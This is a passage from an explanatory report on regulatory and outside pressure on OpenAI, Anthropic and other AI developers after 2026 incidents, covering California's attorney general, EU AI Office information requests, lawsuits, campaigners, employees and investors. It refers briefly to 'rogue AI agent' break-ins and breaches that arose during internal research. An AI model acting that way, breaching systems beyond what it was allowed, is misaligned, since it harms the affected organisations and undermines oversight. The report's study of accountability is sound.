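Bonta also has leverage over OpenAI that he lacks over its rivals. When the company restructured in 2025, he negotiated concessions meant to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). According to Shopifreaks, the binding agreement requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. Bonta could ask for evidence of those reviews even where SB 53 doesn't require OpenAI to publish it.

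At least eight other states have sued OpenAI, accusing it of harming children and giving adults dangerous advice through ChatGPT. Those cases are not about the break-ins of 2026.

Private groups can't enforce SB 53, so some have sued under the unfair competition law instead. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits seek a court order against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs under that law generally have to show that they lost money or property, which may be difficult for campaigners who have never encountered a rogue AI agent.

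### The AI Office's requests

Reports give two dates for the AI Office's first requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, three weeks after the office gained its enforcement powers. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, so he saw the process from their side. The request was titled "Simple request for information", and providers of the most powerful models received extra questions. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, puts the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October.

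Both dates could be right if the AI Office sent a general questionnaire in August and asked the two companies about their incidents later. Or October may be when the public heard about the August requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, described the first requests in a speech on 9 October and mentioned them again in Dublin on 14 October, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Euronews linked them to OpenAI and Anthropic the same day. Two rounds seem more likely, because the Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had hit any EU-based organisations, which would be an odd question to put to the whole industry.

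Neither company was facing formal proceedings in October, although headlines described both as under investigation. A company must answer a request for information, but the request is not an accusation, and the matter can end there. In formal proceedings, the Commission pursues a suspected breach, and the company can defend itself before any decision to fine it. Bonta's subpoena was roughly equivalent to the EU requests, and his lawsuit went a step further than anything the Commission had done.

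On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc explains that Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The companies could reply that the Act's disputed research exemption covers their tests.

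The AI Office wasn't satisfied with what OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about their incidents and requested more, even though both had disclosed more than most of their rivals. In California, the attorney general handled that kind of follow-up. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has also opened a complaints tool, where groups like the Midas Project can send their findings.

### Pressure from outside government

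The press has often acted faster than regulators, as it did with Gemini's hacks and the German wiki. But journalists depend on leaks and can't compel anyone to hand over records. Even members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail", according to Mission Local.

Researchers and campaigners can best hold a developer to account when it has made a promise they can check. The Midas Project needed only OpenAI's framework and three system cards, all public. *OpenAI Report Card* similarly grades the company against its 2025 agreement with California, and concludes that it met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. If developers made their policies vaguer, both these groups and the attorney general would lose their best evidence.

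Employees know more than any of these outsiders and are expensive to replace. More than 1,000 people at leading AI companies have signed a letter calling for slower development. The letter could embarrass a company into disclosing more, although it is mainly about the pace of development.

Customers have some influence too, but there is less evidence that they use it on frontier developers. A hospital or bank can refuse to sign a contract until it has seen the test results it needs. Such pressure may help explain IBM's high score on Stanford's index. A person paying for a chatbot can only cancel, and probably won't do so over an undisclosed risk tier.

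Investors may soon matter more, because Anthropic is selling shares to the public and must describe its risks to buyers. In its 10 November filing, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover, according to the nonprofits' Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint. Investors can sue over material misstatements in such a filing, so Anthropic's lawyers have a reason to be frank, at least about incidents large enough to be material.
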